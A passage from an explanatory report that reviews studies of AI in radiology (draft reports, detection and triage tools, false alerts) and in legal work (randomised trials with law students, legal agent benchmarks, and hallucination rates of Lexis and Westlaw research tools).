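In absolute terms, that is 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. If the effect is real, it would matter to a hospital that reads hundreds of scans a day. It is also consistent with the finding of no difference at Northwestern, because in samples of 400 reports each, rates of 4.8% and 3.3% would produce about 19 and 13 discrepancies, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

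Aidoc produced these figures about its own product and calls the study preliminary. Blinding the reviewers prevents them from favouring the AI, but it doesn't make the two sets of reports comparable. If radiologists used First Read for simpler scans, or if more careful radiologists adopted it first, the assisted reports would contain fewer discrepancies even if the software made no difference. A trial that assigned scans at random would settle this. The results also cover only quality, so they don't show whether radiologists worked more slowly to achieve it.

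### How often are the drafts wrong?

The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) covers 101 studies published up to May 2026, including 36 about chest X-rays. Only five studies were prospective or took place in real clinical work. In 66, the AI worked alone, and many studies measured only how closely its wording matched a reference report. A draft can match nearly every word of the reference and still leave out the "no" in "no fracture". The reviewers judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias, and they could not combine any results because no two studies measured the same thing in a comparable way.

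The most informative study in the review had radiologists judge unedited AI reports and radiologists' own reports on chest X-rays, with 8,580 ratings of each:

| Share of ratings | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Reported a finding that was not there | 11.3% | 9.7% |

By this measure, nearly three in ten AI drafts were unacceptable without changes. However, the raters also rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, so part of the rejection rate reflects disagreement among radiologists. The rate for AI drafts was higher than for radiologists' reports by 0.7 percentage points for missed findings and 1.6 points for false ones. Several raters judged the same reports, so the 8,580 ratings are not independent.

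In another study of chest X-rays, at least half of the raters found the AI's report as good as or better than a clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one set of images and 56.1% from another. The quality of drafts therefore varies a good deal with the hospital and patients, so a result from the developer's own hospital may not hold elsewhere. Both the AI and the clinicians made clinically significant errors in that study.

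An error in an AI draft harms a patient only if the radiologist leaves it in, and experiments that plant errors in drafts are a better way to measure how often that happens. Missed findings are probably harder to catch than false ones, because the draft contains no statement about them for the radiologist to check against the image.

### Does editing use up the time saved?

Checking and correcting AI-drafted reports takes up some of the time they save. At Northwestern, radiologists still spent 15.5% less time per report with AI drafts, even counting this editing.

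One study in Huang, Zhu and Ni's review tested AI drafts of the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report that the referring doctor reads first. Radiologists spent 18.29 seconds editing an AI impression and 12.20 seconds editing one written by a radiologist, and they changed about twice as many words in the AI version. This shows that the AI's impressions were further from what radiologists wanted, but not that AI drafting is slower overall, because the 12.20 seconds excludes the time spent writing the original. The extra six seconds of editing would cancel the benefit only if a radiologist could write an impression from scratch in about that time.

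In a brain MRI study also included in the review, AI help reduced reading time from 61 to 53 seconds (13%). Junior radiologists gained more than senior ones. Since a draft saves the work of composing a report, it will probably save the least time for radiologists who already dictate quickly or have good templates.

### What detection tools find

Detection tools in hospitals usually look for one type of emergency, such as a blood clot or a bleed. When a tool finds a suspected case, it alerts the radiologist, marks the place on the image and often moves the scan to the top of the reading queue (triage). This can help radiologists find disease they would have missed and read urgent scans sooner.

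The potential for extra findings depends largely on how much radiologists miss without the tool. For brain aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, they miss quite a lot. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a test of an Aidoc tool on 3,856 scans at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. The radiologists read the scans as usual, without seeing the AI's results. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

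| | Radiologists alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found | 140 | 165 |
| Aneurysms missed | 55 | 30 |
| False alarms | 11 | 46 |

The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, which increased the number detected by 39%. The published sensitivity was 71.8% for the radiologists and 84.6% for the AI. These figures are consistent only if the total included just the aneurysms that the radiologists or the AI had found. Any that both missed would not have been counted, so the true sensitivity of both was probably lower.

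The radiologists never saw the alerts and might have dismissed some of the 55, so the study measures what the tool could add. It is also unclear how many patients would benefit. Many small aneurysms never burst, and treating one carries risks, so finding more of them raises the same concern about overdiagnosis as finding more early breast cancers.

Radiologists and AI tend to make different mistakes when looking for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centres, the AI alone made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms. Radiologists alone made 29 errors, 17 of them missed clots. Radiologists and AI together made seven, two of them missed clots. This strongly supports combining them, provided that radiologists in a busy department dismiss false alarms as reliably as those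 in the study did.

A much larger study at Northwell suggests smaller gains in routine use. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists and an Aidoc tool agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. The radiologists had seen the AI's output, so some of that agreement may reflect its influence. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) describes an early analysis in which experts reviewed the 708 disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 545 and with the AI in 163, or about one in 200 of all scans. Some figures changed before the study appeared in a journal, so this split is approximate. It still indicates that disagreements justify a second look, but that the AI is wrong in far too many of them to overrule the radiologist.

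A detection tool adds little when radiologists already miss almost nothing. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* covers an older study of bleeding inside the skull, which used 9,954 head scans from 2021. Specialists found 98.6% of bleeds without the AI, made by Aidoc, and 98.9% with it. Their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3% with the AI, which means about five more false alarms per 1,000 scans without a bleed. Aidoc's software has changed since 2021, but no later version could have helped these specialists find many more bleeds. It might help more at a hospital where general radiologists or trainees read head scans at night.

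### Why faster alerts rarely mean faster care

The head-scan study also found no gain in speed. Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without the AI and 149.9 with it. Two studies of pulmonary embolism had similar results.

AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) describes a study of 484 emergency patients with serious clots, some treated before their hospital introduced AI triage and some after. Reports took just over an hour in both periods, and neither the time to treatment nor the length of stay changed significantly. The later period, 2020 to 2022, coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have hidden a benefit. But Michelle Li of Yale, who presented the study, found that patients did no worse at night, when reports took about two hours, than during the day, when they took about half an hour. She concluded that report speed was probably not what limited their recovery.

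The larger study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), followed 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists as a health system introduced an embolism triage tool at eight sites. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, although the number of scans grew by 16%. For patients who had a clot, whom triage is meant to help, the average time rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. Death rates hardly changed.

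The number of these scans that each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The researchers see this as a sign of higher productivity, but it is weak evidence. The total number of scans grew by only 16%, so most of the rise must have come from fewer radiologists sharing them. Ten scans a month is also a very small part of a radiologist's work, so the figure is a poor measure of their total output.

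Triage can shorten the time a scan waits to be read, but not the wait for the scanner or the time the emergency doctor takes to act on the report, so it could help more where scans wait in a queue. Huang and colleagues also used their draft reports to flag unexpected cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in 97,651 X-rays. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists alerted the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department had sent a patient home with a large pneumothorax and called the patient back six hours later. The system caught 24 of the 33 cases that needed urgent attention and raised about one alert a day. However, it ran silently, so nobody acted on the flags and the time saved is hypothetical.

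### Lung nodule software, an exception

Veye Lung Nodules, a tool for detecting small growths in the lungs on chest CT, shortened reporting times at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, researchers there compared 19,190 scans from the year before the hospital introduced the tool with 20,133 from the year after. The median time from opening the scan to signing the report fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, or 14.6%. The researchers estimate that this would save the hospital the work of about half a full-time radiologist.

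This is probably because the software outlines each nodule, measures its volume and calculates its growth since the last scan, which a radiologist would otherwise do by hand. An embolism alert doesn't replace any of the radiologist's work, because the radiologist has to examine the whole scan anyway.

Time savings varied widely between readers. Hall (2026) reports in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* that chest specialists became 25% faster, but general radiologists only 2.6% faster. Emergency scans took 7.1% longer, perhaps because they are rarely done to look for nodules and the software gave readers something extra to deal with.

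The largest saving, 41%, is harder to explain because it was on scans timed to the heartbeat. These are generally used to get a sharp view of the heart and aorta, and nodules are seldom the main concern. Another change between the two years, such as in staffing or report templates, may have contributed. The times also include interruptions, and the study did not check accuracy, so radiologists may have been faster because they looked less carefully.

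### The cost of false alerts

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford and past president of the Radiological Society of North America, argues in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools "can slow radiology down" because someone has to work out which alerts are true. In the aneurysm study, the AI would have raised about 211 alerts over 3,856 scans. Roughly 110 would have pointed to aneurysms that the radiologists found anyway, 55 to aneurysms they missed, and 46 would have been false. If a false alert takes two minutes to dismiss, dismissing all 46 would take about an hour and a half.

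That is little extra work for 55 aneurysms, but it comes from one tool looking for one problem. A hospital that runs ten such tools has ten times the extra work, and some of the tools will look for conditions that radiologists almost never miss. Each alert also takes more work when the radiologist has already finished with a scan and has to reopen it.

False alerts can also reduce accuracy if radiologists accept them. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI systems. Three became significantly faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, but overall accuracy did not improve. For lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, several pairings of radiologist and software did worse than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives. Four of the five radiologists felt more confident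 with the AI.

Radiologists may also learn to ignore a tool that is often wrong, or come to trust it too much. In the embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the tool was right or stopped questioning its findings, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which. Even after five years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them.

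## Does AI make legal work faster and better?

Legal researchers have run at least five randomised trials of AI, whereas most of the evidence on AI-drafted radiology reports comes from before-and-after comparisons. In the legal trials, participants who used AI usually finished sooner, typically by 12% to 37%. Their work was about as good as that of participants without AI when they used a 2023 model, and better when they used models from 2024 and 2025. However, all the participants were law students. Tests of AI working without a lawyer have given seemingly contradictory results.

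### GPT-4 in 2023

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. They had a few hours of training in using the model, and the graders did not know who had used it.

| Task | Change in grade with AI (4-point scale) | Change in time with AI |
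|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

On this scale the step from a B to a B+ is about 0.33, so even the largest gain in quality was less than one step. The time savings were much clearer. Students gained most on the contract, in both quality and speed, and least on the client memo. A contract consists largely of standard clauses, which GPT-4 could reproduce, whereas a memo has to apply the law to one client's facts.

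On the tasks where AI helped most, the quality of work improved more for weaker students than for stronger ones. The time saved was roughly the same for fast and slow workers. Choi and colleagues considered their results a lower limit, because better models and specialised legal products were already being developed.

### A retrieval tool and a reasoning model

In autumn 2024 Schwarcz and colleagues tested two newer tools on 127 students at Minnesota and the University of Michigan. Vincent AI, from the company vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Each student did six tasks, two each with Vincent AI, o1-preview and no AI. The researchers rotated these three conditions so that about a third of the students did each task under each one.

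The abstract of the article, published in 2026, puts the gain in productivity at 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The working paper of March 2025, which LawNext (2025) summarises, gave figures for each tool:

| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of six tasks | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time, on five of six tasks | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
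| Productivity, on five of six tasks | 38% to 115% higher | 34% to 140% higher |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 3 | 11 |

The productivity range narrowed between the two versions, so the other figures may have moved a little too.

Quality improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also improved on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the one clear gain came with o1-preview on a task about a single document that the students had in front of them.

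Neither tool improved the one contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement, whereas in the GPT-4 trial the contract improved most. Each trial included only one contract, so the difference may be due more to the particular assignments than to contracts in general.

*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. If everyone finished every task, students produced 254 pieces of work with each tool, with about one hallucination per 85 pieces for Vincent AI (3 in total) and one per 23 for o1-preview (11 in total). These counts are small, and if the tools were equally prone to hallucination, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because vLex had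 built Vincent AI on a different OpenAI model, GPT-4o.

Two weaknesses affect the trial's time and productivity figures. Students reported their own times, and those who had used AI may have expected to be quicker. The researchers also registered the trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, so registration doesn't show that they chose their measures before seeing the data. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the work. OpenAI and vLex gave free access to their tools but no money.

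### How a productivity gain can exceed 100%

Quality gains and time savings alone do not explain the highest productivity figures, which reach 140%. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving (both 28%) had occurred on the same task, quality per minute would have risen by only 78%.

The rest probably comes from averaging. If the researchers calculated each student's grade per minute and then averaged those ratios, a few very fast students would pull the average up a long way. An invented example with two students in each group shows the effect:

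| | Grade | Minutes | Grade per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each student without AI | 4 | 100 | 0.040 |
| First student with AI | 5 | 30 | 0.167 |
| Second student with AI | 5 | 120 | 0.042 |

With AI, the average grade is 25% higher and the average time 25% lower. Dividing the average grade by the average time gives a productivity gain of 67%. Averaging the two students' grade-to-time ratios instead gives 0.104, a gain of 160%, almost all of it due to the student who finished in half an hour. A firm employing these two students would get two memos from 150 minutes of work instead of 200, or a third more memos per hour, so separate figures for time and quality are more useful for planning than the combined one.

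### Does the benefit last when the AI is gone?

Many lawyers worry that AI helps people write good memos about law they don't understand. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, posted April 2026) tested this. About 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota did four linked tasks on an obscure subject: restrictions that stay on personal property when it changes hands. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first task, and everyone used it for the last.

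| Task | Time limit | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: a memo setting out the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | One group only |
| Comprehension: six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Application: a memo applying the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revision: improving the application memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

The researchers told the AI group to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, check it against the originals and ask follow-up questions. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, these students finished sooner than the control group, and their first memos were 50% to 70% better. The gain in quality was much larger than in either earlier trial. A better model and a more suitable task may each explain part of the difference, since language models are good at condensing a small set of supplied documents.

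The time limit may have exaggerated the gain. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader objected that 75 minutes was too short for students to absorb unfamiliar material and write about it. Schwarcz replied that students had enough time, since the sources came to 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, the researchers had tested the limit beforehand, and the control group took 69.46 minutes on average. But the average could also be that close to the limit because many students ran out of time. Students could read the packet in under half an hour, so they were not merely skimming, but with two hours the control group might have closed some of the gap. The same reader put the AI group's average at 61 minutes, which would be 12% less than the control group's.

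The researchers had predicted, in a registered hypothesis, that the AI group would do worse on the application task because those students had not struggled with the sources on their own. The AI group did better, although no student had AI for that task. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage disappears once the analysis controls for the quality of each student's first memo. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule.

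Another possible explanation is that the AI group worked from better notes. As Midwest Frontier AI describes the task, students could consult their own synthesis memo while they wrote the application memo, and the AI group's synthesis memos were better. This would also make the advantage disappear when the analysis accounts for the quality of the first memo. The multiple-choice questions were the only test without notes. The AI group did not do worse on them, which is somewhat reassuring, but six questions can measure understanding only roughly.

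The distinction may not matter much to a lawyer who can consult the notes. It matters more in a hearing or client meeting, where Schwarcz hopes early use of AI would make junior lawyers better advocates.

### Why some strong drafts got worse

In the revision task, students with weak memos tended to improve them and students with strong memos often made them slightly worse. Schwarcz speculates that students who were tired after nearly three hours, with 20 minutes left, accepted changes that blurred precise wording. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are exhausted or short of time.

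Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern. Any grade includes some luck, such as a generous grader. The memos with the highest first grades had, on average, more good luck than the rest, so their grades would tend to fall in a second grading even if the memos were unchanged. The lowest grades would tend to rise for the same reason. Every student in this task used Gemini, so there was no group revising without AI to show how much of the decline was due to the tool.

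The advice is still sensible, because a strong draft is easier to damage than to improve, and the damage is hard for its author to see. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Schwarcz also recommends using AI on narrow, well-defined parts of a project, and only where the lawyer can assess and explain the AI's reasoning.

### Finding the right passage

Two other trials tested tools for finding information in documents rather than for writing. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) asked 206 students to find relevant text in legal complaints and judge how good the complaints were. Each student saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. The 30% time saving from highlighting, mentioned earlier, came with no loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. Students who had both were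 faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone.

The task probably explains the difference. Highlighting shows readers where to look in the original, but with a one-sentence summary they still have to search the whole document and have more to read. A longer summary might help more on a task that needs only the gist. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and the model was already in commercial use.

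In the newest trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives courts both recommendations and highlighted evidence for reviewing debt claims. When a defendant does not respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the papers meet certain requirements. In Los Angeles only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so usually only the court can catch a defect. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to review a case file that averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have denied 4% outright and awarded less in another 10%.

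One AI tool checks whether a case meets seven requirements, such as whether the company sued within the four-year time limit. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting passages. In a trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the tool. Averaged across the requirements, students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where a requirement called for a long search through the documents, with up to 62% fewer errors and 34% less time.

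This is better evidence on correctness than the writing trials. Three trained annotators had checked each case, and their majority view served as the answer key, so the result does not depend on a grader's taste. Worledge and colleagues call the test conservative because the students had more time than court attorneys do. A court attorney with four minutes has more to gain from the tool but less time to check its recommendations.

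### AI against lawyers and law professors

Several tests grade the AI's own answers, without a human user. The testing company Vals AI (2025) put 210 legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers who did the research by hand. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and readiness to share 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the four tools 74% to 78%.

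LawNext reports that the lawyers scored 71% for accuracy and the tools scored 79% to 81%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products but cited weaker sources, scoring 70% for the quality of its sources against their average of 76%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the tools took seconds or minutes. Lawyers did better in about a third of the question categories, mainly those that involved reconciling conflicting authorities or distinguishing similar cases. The tools' scores fell by 11 points on questions covering several states.

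The Vals results don't include the three largest legal research companies. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew Vincent AI before publication. Companies that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away, so the results may make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. They also don't cover the products that most large firms would consider buying.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, compared AI answers with those of 16 contract law professors. The professors supplied questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. The professors wrote short answers, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that had access to the course textbook. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one in each pair they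 would rather give a student.

The 16 professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time, and each of them chose the AI more often than not. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, compared with 12.06% of professors' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to nearly 40%, and the best of them matched the AI. Longer answers won more often, but length and other stylistic features did not fully explain their preference for the AI. Access to the textbook gave NotebookLM no visible advantage, even on questions the textbook answered.

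The 75% preference rate measures how often judges chose the AI's answers, not how much better those answers were. The questions also came from first-year teaching, where the law is well known and the facts are brief, while a client's problem usually starts with incomplete facts and many documents.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, designed its Legal Agent Benchmark to resemble that kind of work. For example, the AI might have to review the contracts of a company for sale, find every clause that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a report for the deal team. The AI works as an agent, opening files, running searches and creating documents by itself over many steps. A task counts as complete only if the result meets every criterion on a list written by experts.

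In the first results, by Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, the best model completed 7.1% of tasks, at a cost of about $51 and 22 minutes each. Scores have risen since:

| Tester | Date | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| Vals AI | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
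| Artificial Analysis, with a hallucination check | December 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% |

The July figure is from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), in which 13 of 28 models completed no tasks. The later figures are from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the testers used different software and AI judges. Harvey also corrected the test during this period, removing 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If each of those was in a different task, about one task in seven had been impossible, so some of the rise since May may be due to this correction. With only 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points, so the leading models on Vals AI's list, at 23% to 27%, are too close to rank.

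A model can do very good work and still complete few tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.1% of the tasks but met 96.3% of the individual criteria. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the public version of the benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 criteria per task. A model that meets 96.3% of 60 criteria misses about two on an average task. If misses were spread at random, it would complete only 10% of tasks. The actual rate is higher because misses cluster in the harder tasks. With randomly spread misses, a model would have to meet nearly 99% of the criteria to complete half the tasks.

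Two misses in 60 could be as minor as a missing heading, which takes seconds to add, or as serious as an overlooked clause, which could lose the client the deal. Work that meets the criteria can also contain other errors. In Artificial Analysis' version, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than the winner, but averaged 1.68 hallucinations per task that were serious enough to mislead a reader, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. Any serious hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero, so Muse Spark finished with 8.9%.

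### Why the tests disagree

The professors in the Stanford study asked only which of two short answers was better. Vals AI's research test scored each answer, so a tool could lose points on its sources and still beat the lawyers overall. Harvey's rule gives no credit to a report that is right in 59 places and wrong in one. The same memo could easily win most comparisons with a colleague's memo, earn a good grade, and still fail Harvey's test.

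Task length also matters, because an agent that reads 20 contracts has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers a question about one doctrine. The Harvey leaderboards list no scores for lawyers, so a completion rate of 27% cannot establish that AI does worse than a person. A junior associate's first draft might well miss one or two of 60 criteria too. Even so, with a rate that low, someone has to check the AI's work before it goes to a client.

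In the randomised trials, a person checked the AI's output, or at least could. This is one reason o1-preview improved students' work in 2024, even though it is much weaker than the models on the Harvey leaderboard. An incomplete draft can save a lot of time for someone able to finish it.

### From students to practising lawyers

Second- and third-year law students are a reasonable stand-in for new associates, since they will be doing similar tasks within a year or two, but a poorer one for experienced lawyers. Weaker participants gained most from GPT-4, and strong memos improved least when revised with Gemini, which suggests that an expert would see less improvement in quality. Time savings may carry over better, since in the GPT-4 trial they hardly depended on how fast a student was. An experienced lawyer can also spot a wrong answer more quickly. But experienced lawyers rarely draft a contract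 from scratch, as students in a trial do. They can adapt the agreement from the last similar deal, which is already fast and leaves less time for AI to save.

The largest uncertainty is how much time lawyers must spend checking AI-assisted work. A lawyer who files an invented case can face a court sanction and so has to verify every citation, whereas a student who submits one in an experiment may only lose some marks. Schwarcz acknowledges in Insurance Thought Leadership that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has in many contexts taken longer than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. He believes newer tools have changed this. The trials support him for students, but they did not require as much checking as a court filing does.

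The researchers also did part of the lawyer's job in advance. In the Gemini trial, they chose the sources, divided the project into steps and told students how to use the AI at each one. Schwarcz concedes on Leiter Reports that partners seldom do any of this for associates, and that the structure may partly explain how much the AI helped. None of the trials covers negotiating, advising a client who has left out an important fact, or deciding whether to settle.

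There is little evidence from practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which four software lawyers saved substantial time checking licences, but the experiment did not measure the change in accuracy. Schwarcz co-wrote three of the five student trials, all three with participants from Minnesota. A trial by another group in a working law firm would therefore add more evidence than a fourth trial from the same school.

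No trial has followed anyone for longer than a few assignments. Schwarcz considers the long-term effect on lawyers' skills the biggest risk, and a three-hour experiment cannot measure it. He remains wary of letting first-year students rely on AI before they have learned to read cases themselves. The students in the Gemini trial had already spent at least a year learning to analyse law without its help, but later classes may not have.

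## How often does legal AI invent or misstate sources, and why do the errors reach courts?

Lawyers sometimes miss AI hallucinations in their work, which then reach a judge. When researchers tested three leading legal research products in 2024, between one in six and one in three answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. By late November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court decisions about hallucinated material. Nobody knows how often AI-assisted court filings contain such errors.

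### Invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases

Lawyers support a statement about the law by citing an earlier judgment, which the reader can look up. The citation can be wrong in three main ways: the case may not exist, it may not contain the words quoted from it, or it may not support the point. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the last error with an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning.

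Invented cases result from the way language models produce text. An American case citation has a fixed form: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model with no documents to draw on can generate a convincing invented citation as easily as a real one. False quotations arise in much the same way. The model may reproduce the gist of a well-known judgment and put quotation marks around a sentence the judge never wrote.

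Misdescribed cases more often result from misreading the judgment. A judgment sets out, sometimes at length, what each side argued and what the lower courts decided before it gives the court's own conclusion. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Westlaw's tool said a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing what the defendant had announced.

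Retrieval-augmented generation is better at preventing invented cases than misdescribed ones. Software can match each citation to a document in its database and compare a quotation with the original word for word. But to establish whether a judgment supports an argument, someone has to read it, separate the court's ruling from the parties' arguments, and find out whether a later court has overruled it.

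Human checking has the same limitation. A lawyer can find an invented case by typing its citation into a database, but may have to read many pages to find that a real case contradicts the claim it is cited for. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider these subtler errors potentially more dangerous than inventions.

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before testing the tools, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. A grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with them on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

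| Share of answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with a valid source | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete (no answer or no source) | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no documents to consult. But the 17% rate for Ask Practical Law AI is low mainly because the tool left most questions without a complete answer. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

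Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. Length probably explains only part of the difference in error rates. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly over its text, answers as long as Westlaw's would contain at least one error about 31% of the time, well below Westlaw's 44%.

The researchers also compared the documents each tool retrieved with the answer it gave. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it retrieved a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. A stronger language model should reduce reasoning errors,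 but it would help less when the search returns the wrong documents.

A quick check of the citation would miss some errors. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law, citing a real judgment that had overturned the rule. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. The researchers suspect that a safeguard removed citations to overruled cases but left the text based on them, which would have made the least reliable statements harder to check.

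### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had a fair complaint about the first version of the Stanford study. The study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own guidance for lawyers, and not the main Westlaw product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) points out that the study nevertheless quoted an executive's claim, made about the main product, that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". The company had refused the researchers access to that product three times, but granted it after the first results appeared. The product had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools tested.

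Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford-led team had used types of question that it rarely or never sees. The questions were not a representative sample, but Magesh and colleagues were testing vendors' claims that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucinations. They found that hallucinations remained common even on general research questions. Even at 90% accuracy, about one answer in ten would be inaccurate, so a lawyer would have to check them all.

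LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says the company promises linked citations free of hallucinations, but "not perfection". At best, that promise rules out invented cases, but not false claims about real ones. When the Stanford researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real case that another judge had decided.

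These percentages are for the products as they were from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. There seems to be no comparable public test of the current Lexis and Westlaw tools. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still relied on the study's figures. It cited *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as further evidence that retrieval tools hallucinate.

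The Artificial Analysis results in the previous section suggest that the rate now varies greatly among other products, although they come from tasks very different from the short research questions of 2024.

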